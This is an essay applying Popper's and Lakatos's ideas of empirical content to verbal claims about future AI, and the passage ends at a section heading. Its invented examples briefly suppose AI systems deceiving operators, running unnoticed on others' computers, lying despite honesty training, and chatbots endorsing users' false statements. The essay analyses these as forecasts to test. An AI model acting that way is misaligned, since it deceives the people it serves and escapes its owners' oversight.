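# Measuring the empirical content of qualitative claims about future AI

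## What does it mean for one claim to say more than another?

The empirical content of a claim is everything observable that the claim rules out. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the term this meaning in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934) and used it to judge whether a new theory improved on an old one. Many of his examples came from physics, where theories come with equations. Much of the argument about future artificial intelligence (AI) is in ordinary words and concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Critics object that no event could ever contradict some of these arguments. To assess that objection, we need a way to tell how much a verbal claim rules out, or at least whether it rules out more than another claim does.

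One claim says more than another if it rules out more. Popper wrote of laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". For example, one forecaster predicts rain in Vienna tomorrow, and another predicts rain there before noon tomorrow. A dry day would prove both wrong, while a dry morning followed by a wet afternoon would prove only the second wrong. The second forecaster runs a greater risk of error and, if right, tells the listener more. No weather could contradict a forecast that it will either rain or not rain tomorrow, so Popper refused to call it an empirical statement.

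The two rain forecasts are easy to compare because whatever contradicts the first also contradicts the second. Popper made this pattern into a formal test, the subclass relation. Most pairs of claims are harder to compare, and exact terms help explain why.

### Basic statements and potential falsifiers

A *basic statement* reports that a particular observable event occurs at a particular place and time. "The rain gauge in the city park is dry at noon on 4 May" is a basic statement, but "Vienna is a rainy city" is not. Popper required that any suitably placed observer be able to check a basic statement, so that nobody's feeling of certainty could settle whether it was true. Basic statements include every self-consistent report of this kind, true or false, so some contradict one another, such as the statement above and the statement that the same gauge is full at the same time.

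A *potential falsifier* of a claim is a basic statement that, if accepted, would contradict the claim. The claim's *empirical content* is the class of all its potential falsifiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the law of the conservation of energy, which a report of a perpetual motion machine at a definite place and time would contradict. That report belongs to the law's content even if nobody has ever seen such a machine. A claim does not restrict anything outside its class of potential falsifiers, so a forecast of rain before noon leaves the wind and the temperature open.

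Many forecasts about AI are conditional: if developers train a system in a certain way, it will behave in a certain way. On Popper's account, a report that both the condition held and the predicted behavior failed to appear would contradict such a forecast. The forecast has the same content even if no developer ever trains a system in that way, because content depends on which observations are possible, whether or not anyone has made them.

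The claim that an AI system will some day govern a country somewhere has no deadline, so no report about a particular place and time can contradict it. The event could still happen later. Popper called statements of this form purely existential and assigned them no empirical content. Adding a deadline would give the claim empirical content, because a survey of every government up to that date could prove it wrong.

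General claims seldom contradict any observation on their own. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, an astronomer cannot predict what will appear in the night sky from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation alone. The astronomer also needs the positions, masses and velocities of the heavenly bodies. An added assumption that people need in order to draw predictions from a central claim is an *auxiliary hypothesis*. When the prediction fails, it follows only that the central claim or at least one added assumption is false. The error may be in Newton's laws or in somebody's estimate of a planet's mass. Claims about AI have the same structure. A claim about what "advanced" systems will do yields no prediction about the system in a given laboratory until someone adds that this system counts as advanced.

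### Four kinds of claim

The wording of a claim can make its potential falsifiers easier or harder to list. A *quantitative* claim gives a number or a range, such as that the best AI system at the end of 2028 will solve between 80 and 90 percent of the problems on a named mathematics test. An *ordinal* claim gives the order in which several things will rank but not the distances between them, such as that AI systems will match the best human experts first in programming, then in chemistry, then in diplomacy. A *directional* claim is the simplest kind of ordinal claim. It specifies only that a quantity will rise or fall, or that one quantity will exceed another, such as that larger models will make fewer factual errors than smaller ones with the same training data. A *merely verbal* claim, such as "Advanced AI systems will be difficult to control", gives neither a number nor an order.

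A quantitative claim can have less content than a qualitative one, so this list is not a ranking from most content to least. The prediction that a system will score between 1 and 99 percent is quantitative but rules out almost nothing. The qualitative claim "No computer will ever beat the world champion at chess" rules out every such victory at any place and time. "Difficult to control" has a different problem, because two people could accept all the same reports about a system and still disagree about whether controlling it had been difficult. They would therefore list different potential falsifiers for the same sentence.

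A disputed example from AI safety is the claim that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". It means roughly that a system's abilities carry over to unfamiliar situations better than its tendency to pursue what its developers intend. The word "further" gives the claim the form of a directional prediction, but the claim does not specify a scale for measuring how far either one generalizes.

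### Why anyone wants the comparison

People rarely give up a theory at its first failed prediction, and Popper conceded that logic doesn't require them to. They can add an assumption, quietly change a definition, or distrust the experimenter or the theorist who derived the prediction. Popper therefore proposed a methodological rule that a new auxiliary hypothesis should be accepted only if it makes the whole system more testable, so that the amended theory rules out more than the old one did. He made an exception for harmless one-off assumptions, such as the assumption that a measurement nobody can repeat was an error.

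Suppose a planet strays from the path that Newton's theory predicts. An astronomer may conjecture that an unseen body is pulling the planet off course, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the natural step for a follower of Newton. This conjecture risks being refuted, because other astronomers can work out where the body should be and look for it. Alternatively, the astronomer may say that all bodies obey Newton's laws "except for seventeen anomalous ones", a phrase that the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1968) used in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* for the kind of evasion that Popper's rule forbids. This change is *ad hoc*, meaning that it removes a conflict with the evidence without adding anything that can be tested independently.

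Lakatos concluded that we should judge a series of theories rather than a single one. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he asked whether each new version had excess content, meaning predictions that its predecessor lacked, and he dismissed repairs that only reinterpreted the old words. On his view, as on Popper's, telling whether a rescue was ad hoc requires comparing what the rescued claim rules out with what the earlier version ruled out.

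Suppose a researcher claims that no system with honesty training will lie to its users, and then one does. The researcher might reply that the system cannot have had genuine honesty training. If the lie is the only evidence for that, no lie could ever contradict the claim, and it has lost its content. The researcher might instead reply that one faulty batch of training data caused the lie, and that every other system trained on that batch will lie in the same situation. This adds something to test, because honest behaviour from any of those systems in that situation would contradict the new claim but not the original. But the new claim also permits some lies that the original ruled out. Even a reasonable revision can therefore lose some content while gaining some, and calling it an improvement overall requires judging which is larger.

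Such judgments are easy to get wrong, as one of Popper's own examples shows. Physicists once thought that light travels through a medium called the ether, but an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz explained this by proposing that moving bodies contract in the direction of their motion. In 1934 Popper cited their proposal as an unsatisfactory auxiliary hypothesis with no falsifiable consequences. In a later footnote he called that a mistake and credited Adolf Grünbaum with pointing it out. He now claimed only that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's special relativity, and so could still illustrate how hypotheses can be ad hoc to different degrees.

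Lakatos doubted that the contents of different theories can generally be compared. He argued that the comparison requires so many decisions about what counts as an observation, and which anomalies count against a theory, that the result is "hopelessly arbitrary". He thought it possible only when one theory supersedes another. A charge of ad hoc rescue meets that condition because it compares a claim with its own earlier version, but a dispute between two rival camps about where AI is heading usually does not.

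### Content, probability, truth and support

Adding detail to a forecast raises its content and lowers its chance of being right. Rain before noon cannot be more probable than rain at some time that day, because any day with rain before noon is a day with rain. Popper argued more generally that whenever the contents of two statements can be compared, the one that rules out less is more probable "by virtue of its logical form". He concluded that science should prefer improbable theories, since these are the informative ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this conclusion with the view of many social scientists.

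Probability in this sense takes no account of evidence, and it is easy to confuse with the confidence a well-informed person has in a forecast. An almanac gives tomorrow's sunrise to the minute. That prediction rules out every other minute of the day, but anyone who knows the almanac's record will be nearly certain of it. Readers therefore cannot tell from the percentage alone whether a forecaster who assigns a 95 percent probability to a claim about AI is making a bold claim on excellent evidence or a claim so loose that it could hardly fail.

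How much a claim says is also separate from whether it is true. The claim that no computer would ever beat the world chess champion was rich in content but false, as IBM's Deep Blue showed in 1997 by defeating Garry Kasparov. The claim that it will rain or not rain tomorrow is true and has no content. Lakatos wrote, "Empirical content has nothing to do with truth or falsity." His reason was partly historical. When Einstein's theory replaced Newton's, both faced known counterevidence, and physicists could still ask which predicted more. Similarly, two forecasts about AI may both turn out wrong, and one may have ruled out more than the other.

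The evidence for a claim can change while its content stays the same. If the Earth circles the sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and astronomers looked for this shift without success until 1838, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their instruments became good enough to detect it. Throughout those three centuries, the theory ruled out a sky in which no star ever shifts.

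Popper (1962) drew on his own experience in *Conjectures and Refutations* to argue that a claim's content limits how much support it can earn. He recalled describing a child's case in 1919 to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained it at once by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain any behaviour, including both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child. In the same year, Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to test Einstein's prediction that the sun bends their light. The photographs might have shown no bending, which is what everybody before Einstein would have expected. Popper concluded that an observation supports a theory only if it could have gone against it. By that standard, a claim that rules out nothing gains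 no support from events that fit it, however many there are.

A claim with little content can still be important. Popper thought that much of what Freud and Adler wrote might be of considerable importance and might one day become testable. He also pointed out that Newton's account of the tides developed from the astrologers' belief that the heavenly bodies influence events on Earth. A vague warning about AI may likewise deserve attention because of what is at stake. But until someone states what would count against it, its defenders cannot cite the latest incident as evidence for it.

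## How did Popper compare content, and which verbal claims can his method rank?

Popper devoted a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* to comparing how much different theories rule out. He represented all possible basic statements as the area of a circle, with each possible event as a very narrow sector. A theory forbids some sectors and permits the rest, and its content is greater when the forbidden part is wider. The best possible theory would forbid everything except what actually happens.

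Popper showed that we can't simply measure the forbidden part of the picture, though it looks measurable. He proposed a comparison instead, which can rank some pairs of claims but not others. It needs no numbers, so we can use it on claims in ordinary words.

### Why counting falsifiers fails

Every claim that has any potential falsifiers has infinitely many. Suppose a forecaster says it will rain in Vienna's city park tomorrow. The report "The park's rain gauge stayed dry all day" contradicts the forecast. So does "The gauge stayed dry all day and one tram passed", or the same report with two trams, or three. Popper's general point was that joining a forbidden event to any other event gives another forbidden event.

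Mathematicians count two infinite classes as equally large if they can pair off the members one to one. By this standard there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because each whole number pairs with its double. Popper noted that all theories likewise have equally many potential falsifiers. The statements of a language fit into one endless numbered list, and any infinite selection from that list can be renumbered from the beginning. A sweeping law of physics therefore has no more potential falsifiers than a forecast of rain in one park. Popper added that measuring these classes as we measure lengths or areas fails for similar reasons.

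Popper compared content mainly by checking whether one set includes all of another and more. Most people feel that there are more whole numbers than even numbers for the same reason, because the whole numbers include all the even ones and others besides.

### The subclass relation

Write F(x) for the class of potential falsifiers of a claim x. The *subclass relation* gives one of three verdicts on any two claims x and y:

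- x has *more* content than y if F(x) contains everything in F(y) and something else as well.
- x and y have *equal* content if F(x) and F(y) are the same class.
- x and y are *non-comparable* if each forbids something that the other allows.

Popper assigned a degree of falsifiability of zero to any claim that no observation could contradict, because its class of falsifiers is empty. He assigned a degree of one to a self-contradiction, such as the forecast that the gauge will both stay dry all day and overflow at noon. A self-contradiction forbids every basic statement, so it has maximum content, but it is worthless because no observation is consistent with it. Popper concluded from these two limits that an empirical claim must be both falsifiable and consistent.

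Between the limits, the claims form a partial order. If x has more content than y, and y more than z, then x has more than z, but some pairs have no ranking. Descent in a family works the same way, since a grandmother comes before her daughter and granddaughter, but two cousins have no order between them. Popper drew the structure as a web of paths running from the self-contradiction down to the empty claims, with some paths crossing.

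We can number the claims along a single path. Rain before nine tomorrow could get 0.6, rain before noon 0.4, and rain at any time tomorrow 0.2. Any other numbers in the same order would do just as well. But if we give 0.3 to a forecast of strong wind, which lies on a different path, we imply that it has more content than the forecast of rain at any time and less than the forecast of rain before noon, and neither is true. Popper said that numbering all statements would only make the non-comparable ones comparable by decree.

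Nobody can compare two infinite classes member by member, so Popper asked whether one claim entails the other. If x entails y, then whatever contradicts y also contradicts x, so x has at least as much content as y.

The shortcut has one exception, which is when the stronger claim adds only something that no observation could contradict. An example is the forecast "It will rain in the park before noon tomorrow, and somewhere in the universe there is a planet made of diamond." This is logically stronger than the plain rain forecast, because it entails that forecast and isn't entailed by it. But no observation could contradict the part about the planet, so the two forecasts have the same potential falsifiers. Popper therefore distinguished a statement's empirical content from its logical content, meaning everything non-trivial that follows from it, which a forecaster can increase without any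 added risk of being refuted.

### Universality and precision

Popper identified two ways one general claim can forbid more than another. It can cover more cases, which he called greater *universality*, or it can say more specifically what happens in them, which he called greater *precision*. In a claim of the form "For every x, if x is an A, then x is a B," widening A increases universality and narrowing B increases precision.

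He illustrated this with four possible laws about closed orbits. Since a circle is a special case of an ellipse, the laws fit into a small table:

| | The orbits are circles | The orbits are ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| **All heavenly bodies** | most universal and most precise | universal, less precise |
| **Planets only** | precise, less universal | least universal and least precise |

The law that all heavenly bodies move in circles entails the other three laws, including the law that planets move in ellipses, which the remaining two also entail. Those two, "Planets move in circles" and "All heavenly bodies move in ellipses", are non-comparable because each forbids something the other allows. A planet on an elongated ellipse would refute only the law about planets, and a moon on an egg-shaped orbit would refute only the law about all heavenly bodies.

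In general, a claim that is at least as universal and at least as precise as another has at least as much content, because it entails the other. Suppose that every A is a B, that C is a narrower class inside A, and that D is a wider class containing B. Any C is an A, so it is a B, and therefore a D. Hence "Every A is a B" entails "Every C is a D". If one claim is more universal and the other more precise, neither follows from the other.

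### The same pattern in claims about chatbots

Popper's orbits have geometry to help them, so it is worth checking that the method survives in a subject without any. Developers often train chatbots on human ratings: people score the chatbot's answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more frequent. Suppose a critic suspects that this teaches chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. To test the suspicion, researchers could take two versions of a chatbot that differ only in this training, show both the same list of false statements by users, and record what share each version endorses. The critic might make any of four claims (all invented here):

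- *p*: In every chatbot, the training raises that share by at least ten percentage points.
- *q*: In every chatbot from a US company, the training raises it by at least ten percentage points.
- *r*: In every chatbot, the training raises it.
- *s*: In every chatbot from a US company, the training raises it.

Chatbots from US companies are chatbots, so *p* entails *q*, and *r* entails *s*. A rise of at least ten points is a rise, so *p* entails *r*, and *q* entails *s*. Four possible test results show which claims have which falsifiers:

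| Effect of the training | *p* | *q* | *r* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chatbot, up 4 points | refuted | refuted | allowed | allowed |
| US chatbot, down 3 points | refuted | refuted | refuted | refuted |
| French chatbot, up 4 points | refuted | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| French chatbot, down 3 points | refuted | allowed | refuted | allowed |

Every result that refutes *s* also refutes the other three claims, and all four results refute *p*. But *q* and *r* are non-comparable, like the law about planetary circles and the law about ellipses in general. A US chatbot that goes up by 4 points refutes only the claims with the ten-point threshold, which include *q* but not *r*. A French chatbot that goes down refutes *r* but not *q*.

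*q* and *r* are each refuted in two rows, but this doesn't show that they have equal content, because the tie depends on which rows the table includes. If we add a row for a US chatbot that goes up by 5 points, *q* is refuted in three rows and *r* in only two. If we then add a row for a Canadian chatbot that goes down, *r* is refuted in three as well.

The method ranks *r* above *s* although neither contains a number. It works only when one claim is nested inside the other, and numbers don't guarantee that. Suppose one forecaster says that the best AI system will score between 70 and 72 percent on some test next year, and another says between 80 and 99 percent. The subclass relation can't rank these forecasts, because a score of 90 would refute only the first and a score of 71 would refute only the second. Most people would still say that the first is more informative. The same problem arises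 whenever two self-consistent forecasts of one result contradict each other, as those of rival camps usually do.

This is a severe limit, but the method handles one common move in argument well. Suppose the critic starts with *p*, somebody produces a French chatbot that went up by only 4 points, and the critic replies that the claim was really about US companies. The critic has moved from *p* to *q*, which forbids only part of what *p* forbade, even if the critic calls this a clarification. People can establish this without agreeing on a scale of content or on whether the critic is right about chatbots.

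*The empirical content of theories in judgment and decision making* (Glöckner and Betsch, 2011) uses universality and precision to assess psychological theories of how people choose. One theory is that people choose the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A richer version adds that people will be more confident the further apart the expected values are. The richer version has more content because every finding that refutes the original also refutes it, and findings about confidence can refute it too.

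They also compared the expected-value theory with the priority heuristic. As they state it, the heuristic predicts that people will choose the gamble with the higher minimum payoff, but only when there are two gambles, neither is better in every respect, and their expected values are not too far apart. The expected-value theory covers more situations, so they are right to call it more universal, but the two theories are non-comparable in content because each can be refuted by a choice that fits the other. If somebody is offered either a sure $30 or an even chance of $100 or nothing, the expected-value theory predicts the risky option, which is worth $50 on average, and the heuristic predicts the sure $30.

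When one theory really is nested within another, the ranking can be a reason to discard the narrower one. Glöckner and Betsch consider a heuristic on which people decide by the single most reliable clue that separates the options, limited to situations where the burden of looking up more clues would outweigh the benefit. Expected utility theory, which includes this trade-off, predicts the same choices in those situations and also makes predictions elsewhere, so they conclude that the restricted heuristic is obsolete. More generally, they would discard a new theory without testing it if an existing theory is both more universal and more precise.

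### "May", "some day" and deadlines

Small words can remove a claim's content altogether. Compare two statements:

- No AI system will ever run for a year on computers whose owners don't know about it.
- Some AI system will some day run for a year on computers whose owners don't know about it.

The two statements are exact denials of each other. Popper called statements of the first form strictly universal. The second is purely existential, like the claim that an AI system will some day govern a country, and so has no empirical content. Popper pointed out that observation can settle each form in only one direction. A single documented case would refute the first statement and establish the second, but nobody can search all places and times to establish the first or refute the second. So only the person who says "never" risks refutation.

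"An AI system may run in secret for a year" is an even weaker claim than "Some AI system will some day run in secret for a year." If no system ever does, the second claim was false, although nobody will ever be able to show it. The first could still have been true. Popper's test nevertheless gives both claims the same content as "It will rain or it will not," because their classes of falsifiers are empty.

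A claim that looks universal can have the same problem. "Every highly capable AI system will eventually deceive its operators" sets no deadline, so a system that has been honest for ten years could still deceive them in the eleventh. A system's record is complete only once its operators have shut it down for good, and even then a defender can reply that it would have deceived them with more time. Replacing "eventually" with "within a year of its release" would set a deadline for the test.

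Psychologists have published theories with the same defect. Glöckner and Betsch give the example "Some decision makers may sometimes use strategy X". One person who uses the strategy proves this statement, and no number of people who do something else can refute it. Glöckner and Betsch suggest stating a proportion instead, for instance that more than 50 percent of people will use the strategy under stated conditions. A cautious theorist could say more than 1 percent. Either version rules out some results, provided that researchers can measure the proportion accurately enough. The two also criticize theories that explain behavior by an open-ended list of mental shortcuts. The theorist can add a shortcut to account for anything people do, so such a theory has no precision until someone specifies the full list.

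Adding a deadline, the usual fix for a "some day" claim, is not always enough to make the claim falsifiable. Basic statements report what is present or happening, so "There is no raven here" does not qualify. A basic statement can include an absence only as part of something an observer can find. In Popper's example of a pointer on an instrument, "There is a pointer here, and no pointer here is moving" amounts to "There is a pointer at rest here", which is a basic statement.

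Suppose a forecaster predicts that, by the end of 2030, an AI system will have run in secret for a year somewhere. If 2031 arrives with no known case, believers can say that the system is still hidden, because the deadline limits the time but not the places to search. To give the prediction usable content, the forecaster has to limit the places too, for instance by predicting that auditors will find such a system on at least one of 500 named machines by that date. The prediction would then be contradicted by 500 inspection records, each showing that a machine ran only its owner's software throughout.

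Once claims have deadlines, the subclass relation can often rank them. Anything that happens before 2029 also happens before 2031, so a prediction with the earlier deadline entails the same prediction with the later one and has more content. Content decreases as the deadline moves later, and a prediction that something will happen "some day" has none. The ranking can fail again if the event changes along with the date. "At least one of these twenty companies will replace its chief executive with an AI system before 2029" and "At least ten of them will do so before 2031" are non-comparable. The first would be wrong and the second right if ten companies made the change in 2030 and none did earlier. The reverse would hold if one company made it in 2028 and no others followed.

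Popper thought that existential statements could be useful. The periodic table had led chemists to believe that an element with atomic number 72 existed. According to Popper, every attempt to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, and chemists then discovered hafnium. They could not have tested the bare statement that the element existed. Popper later added that an existential statement can contribute to the content of a larger theory that includes it. By analogy, a warning that some AI system will one day do a certain thing gains content when it comes with a theory of which systems will do it and under what conditions.

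### Counting the observations that a refutation needs

Popper also wanted to compare claims that are not nested, so he proposed a second method, which counts the observations needed to refute a claim. The fewer observations needed, the more content the claim has.

Suppose astronomers mark a planet's positions on a chart, and somebody says that the orbit is a circle without giving its center or radius. Three positions determine a circle, so it takes a fourth, lying off that circle, to refute the claim. A parabola takes four positions to determine and five to refute. An ellipse takes five to determine, so Popper reckoned that a refutation needs six. He defined a claim's *dimension* as the largest number of observations that can never refute it, which is three for circles, four for parabolas and five for ellipses. The dimension equals the number of quantities that the claim leaves open, which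 for a circle are the two coordinates of the center and the radius.

The subclass relation can't rank a claim about circles against one about parabolas, because no circle is a parabola. The claim about circles has more content by the second method, which compares the claims' dimensions. Popper thought that Johannes Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses, succeeded partly because he started with circles. The circle hypothesis was easy enough to refute that Kepler got a clear negative answer and could move on.

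This counting depends on what is treated as one observation. In the planetary example, it is a position on the chart, but somebody could count the horizontal and vertical coordinates as two observations. Similarly, "There is a glass of water here" splits into "There is a glass of fluid here" and "There is water here", and Popper saw no natural end to such splitting. He therefore let the investigator choose a standard form of report, such as "The pointer of this instrument lies between these two marks", and count every report of that form as one unit. He called these reports *relatively atomic* statements. A claim's dimension is always relative to this choice, and two claims have comparable dimensions only if the same choice suits both.

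For the claims about chatbots, the natural unit is one test result, which states how many points a named company's named chatbot gained or lost. A single result can refute any of the four claims, so they all have the same dimension. Yet *p* forbids more than the other three. In such cases, Popper gave priority to the subclass relation because it is the more sensitive method. The shared dimension of *q* and *r* therefore doesn't show that they have equal content. Dimension is useful mainly for claims about the shape of a curve, such as a forecast that test scores will rise in a straight line as developers use more computing power.

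Even for curves, Popper's figures don't follow from his own definition, as Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik showed in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009). A straight line crosses an ellipse at most twice, so three positions in a line are enough to refute the claim that an orbit is an ellipse. The claim's dimension is therefore two, or three if the measurements are slightly inexact, rather than Popper's five. Three positions in a line also refute a circle, so the definition, taken literally, gives circles and ellipses the same dimension. Counting adjustable quantities doesn't solve the problem. Corfield and colleagues point to a family of wave-shaped curves with a single adjustable number that can match any pattern of plus and minus labels on as many points as one likes, if the points are suitably placed.

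Popper's dimension has been compared with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard tool in the theory of machine learning. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that, however they are labeled, some rule in the family fits them. Popper's dimension, by contrast, is one less than the smallest number of points that can refute the family.

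### What a single scale would require

Neither method puts all claims on one scale. In a note later added to the chapter, Popper wrote that any attempt to do so "must contain an arbitrary, extra-logical element". His example was the statement that all adult men are more than two feet high. To say how much this rules out, we need a measure of how much of the range of possible heights lies below two feet, and logic doesn't supply one. Popper allowed that people can construct artificial languages with a built-in measure of content, but the measure will reflect the builder's choices.

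The choice of scale matters for chatbots too. Suppose the training raises the share of false statements one chatbot endorses from 2 to 4 percent, and another's from 60 to 72 percent. The second chatbot's share rose six times as much in percentage points, but the first's doubled while the second's grew by a fifth. A critic who predicted a rise of at least ten percentage points would be wrong about the first chatbot, and a critic who predicted a proportional rise of at least one half would be wrong about the second. We can't say which critic ruled out more without deciding how to weigh percentage points against proportions.

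Popper proposed measuring a claim's content as one minus its logical probability. He found that this measure can't distinguish between unrestricted laws. If each new case independently has an even chance of obeying a law, the chance that *n* cases all obey it is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. Every law about endlessly many cases then has a probability of zero and a content of one, whether it says that planets move in circles or in ellipses. The two laws still differ under the subclass relation, and Popper preserved this difference by comparing them in very large but finite worlds. Anyone measuring verbal forecasts numerically has to make similar decisions about which cases and outcomes to include.

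Popper nevertheless had a good argument for measuring things where we can. He called the class of observations that a claim permits its *range*, the counterpart of its content. Two theories may differ by less than current instruments can detect, which leaves a zone where no result counts against either theory. Better instruments shrink that zone, as does a longer list of false statements in the chatbot test. With 100 statements, the typical chance error in a share near one half is about 5 percentage points, so a measured rise of 8 points is weak evidence about whether the true rise reached 10. With 10,000 statements, the typical error is about half a point, and the same result would be strong evidence against *p*.

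Measurement also lets us say how sharp the boundary of a claim is. Physicists report a quantity with a margin of error. Popper cited Robert Millikan's figure for the charge of the electron, 4.774 ± 0.005 in the units of the time. He observed that such a margin is informative only if its two ends are much more exact than the measurement, and that their exactness is also limited. Someone who judges the pitch of a note by ear can also give a margin, but cannot say how exact its ends are. Popper concluded that without a method of measurement the margin remains vague.

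The graders in the chatbot test have to judge by ear in this sense, because they must decide whether a reply such as "That's an interesting way to see it" endorses the user's false statement. If they disagree about one reply in ten, a longer list of statements will reduce the error from chance but not the rate of disagreement.

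## Does Lakatos's excess content work when the claims contradict each other?

Lakatos's excess content is meant for comparing a revised claim with the version it replaces, but the two often contradict each other. For example, the claim that there are eight planets contradicts the claim that there are only seven. The subclass relation can't rank claims that contradict each other about what can be observed.

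### Why the subclass relation fails

A claim is *purely empirical* if it is true whenever all its potential falsifiers are false. Observation can therefore test every part of such a claim. Let x and y be purely empirical claims that are each consistent but contradict each other.

1. Suppose that x forbids everything that y forbids.
2. If x is true, all of x's potential falsifiers are false, so all of y's are false too.
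3. Since y is purely empirical, y is then true. So x entails y.
4. But x and y contradict each other, so x also entails that y is false.
5. So x contradicts itself, although we assumed that it was consistent.

The same steps with x and y exchanged show that y can't forbid everything that x forbids. The two claims are therefore non-comparable, even if one looks much bolder. This is why Popper's method couldn't rank a forecast that a score will fall between 70 and 72 percent against a forecast that it will fall between 80 and 99 percent.

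The argument depends on the claims being purely empirical. Suppose one forecaster predicts that an undetectable spirit will send rain before noon tomorrow, and another predicts rain some time tomorrow but says no spirit will send it. The forecasts contradict each other, but only about the spirit, and the first still rules out more possible weather. Rival theories are seldom exceptions of this kind, because they usually disagree about what observers will see.

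In 1976 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum used this difficulty to criticize Popper in three papers. Popper had described a theory's content in five ways: everything that follows from it, every statement that contradicts it, its potential falsifiers, the questions formed by putting a question mark after each of its consequences, and the questions it answers. According to the philosopher Worrall in *Adhocness and Content-Increase* (2003), Grünbaum showed that none of the five supports Popper's judgment that Einstein's theory has more content than Newton's. The two theories disagree about some observations, so each has consequences and falsifiers that the other lacks.

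Counting the questions a theory answers looks like the most promising measure, because two theories can give different answers to the same question. A theory would then have more content than its rival if it answered all the rival's questions and others besides. The philosopher David Miller objects that a theory that seems to answer more questions can leave one of its rival's unanswered. Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, illustrates this with two reports about a penguin. One describes a light front. The other describes a dark front and a dark back, so it seems to answer more questions. But only the first report answers the question "Does it have a light front or a light head?" The answer is yes if the front is light, whereas the second report rules out a light front but leaves the color of the head open.

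The same construction works for any two theories that contradict each other. Take a statement *q* that the old theory implies and the new one rules out, and any statement *r* that the new theory leaves open. The old theory implies "*q* or *r*". The new theory leaves "*q* or *r*" open, because once *q* is false, its truth depends only on *r*. A new theory that contradicts an old one can therefore settle every question the old one settles only if it leaves no question open.

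Popper's numerical measure of content, one minus logical probability, doesn't help either. It gives every universal theory the maximum, so Newton's theory ties with Einstein's, and Newton's theory scores the same whether astronomers combine it with seven planets or eight. Popper hoped to recover such differences by comparing theories in finite worlds, but that requires a probability for each case, and logic doesn't supply one for rival theories of gravitation.

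Some philosophers think Popper's position can survive these objections. Rochefort-Maranda, in *A Reply to Grünbaum's Challenge to Popperian Falsificationism*, calls Grünbaum's arguments "either fallacious or surmountable". The charge of fallacy mainly concerns a separate dispute over whether science relies on induction. For comparing theories, Rochefort-Maranda proposes four non-logical criteria. That may well be the right approach, but it doesn't refute the five steps above, which show only that theories can't be ranked by logic alone.

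### Neptune and the change of one assumption

Grünbaum argued that changing a single auxiliary hypothesis is enough to cause this problem, even if no whole theory falls as Newton's did. His example was one of the great successes of Newtonian astronomy.

In the early 1840s Uranus, then the outermost known planet, was straying from its calculated path. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each assumed that Newton's laws were correct and worked out what unseen planet could be responsible. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted position. Popper described the new system as the original theory plus a testable auxiliary hypothesis, and concluded that its content was greater. But the original system included the assumption that there were only seven planets, which an eighth planet contradicted. Astronomers had to drop that assumption, and with it they lost some falsifiers, since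 the assumption would have been falsified by the sighting of Neptune.

The philosopher Alan Musgrave concluded that the new system was no more falsifiable than the old one, and that the two differed in how well observation had supported them. Bamford agrees, but with the correction that the old system ruled out an unknown body at that position only if it was large enough to disturb Uranus noticeably. Astronomers also left the Earth's moon out of the calculation without denying that it exists. Our knowledge plainly grew in 1846, and Bamford suspects that Popper mistakenly inferred that the content of the theory grew with it.

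The researcher who blamed a system's lie on a faulty batch of training data is in the same position as Adams and Le Verrier. The original claim was that no system with honesty training will lie, and the revised claim is that every such system trained on that batch will. If there are other honesty-trained systems that were trained on the batch, the two claims contradict each other, and counting falsifiers cannot show that the revision is an improvement.

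### Lakatos's three conditions

Lakatos proposed a comparison that doesn't involve everything the two theories forbid. He regarded a theory T as falsified if and only if somebody has proposed another theory T′ that meets three conditions:

1. T′ has excess empirical content over T. That is, it predicts *novel facts*, which are facts that T makes improbable or even forbids.
2. T′ explains the previous success of T. That is, the content of T′ includes all the unrefuted content of T, within the limits of observational error.
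3. Observation has corroborated some of the excess content.

These conditions allow T′ to contradict T. A novel fact may be one that T forbids, and T′ doesn't have to preserve the parts of T that have failed. T′ may also depart slightly, within observational error, from predictions that T got right.

Read literally, though, the requirement to keep the old theory's unrefuted content brings back Grünbaum's problem. Before anyone saw Neptune, nobody had refuted the old system's prediction that no such planet would appear, and the new system contradicted it. Even after the discovery, the two systems disagreed about many observations that nobody had yet made. The requirement makes sense only if we stress Lakatos's other phrase for it, "previous success". T′ then has to reproduce the much smaller set of T's predictions that people have checked and found correct.

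Lakatos called a series of theories *theoretically progressive* if each new theory predicts some novel fact, and *empirically progressive* if observation also corroborates some of these predictions. He called a series progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. We can check for theoretical progress immediately by working out what the new theory implies, but empirical progress may take decades to appear.

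Lakatos invented a story that shows how much the two can differ. A planet strays from the path Newton's theory predicts, and a physicist proposes that a smaller planet, too faint for existing telescopes, is pulling it. Astronomers spend three years building a bigger telescope and find nothing. The physicist suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the small planet, but a satellite finds no cloud. The physicist then suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each proposal predicts something that an instrument could find, so Lakatos counted every step as an increase in content.

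Lakatos required theoretical progress at every step but empirical progress only "every now and then". He wanted scientists to be free to persist with a good idea through early failures, and he set no limit on how long they could wait for empirical progress. People with a bad idea have the same freedom, and so does anyone who revises an argument about AI risk after a failed prediction. The third condition is therefore more useful for recording what a series has achieved so far than for deciding when to abandon it.

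### What makes a fact novel

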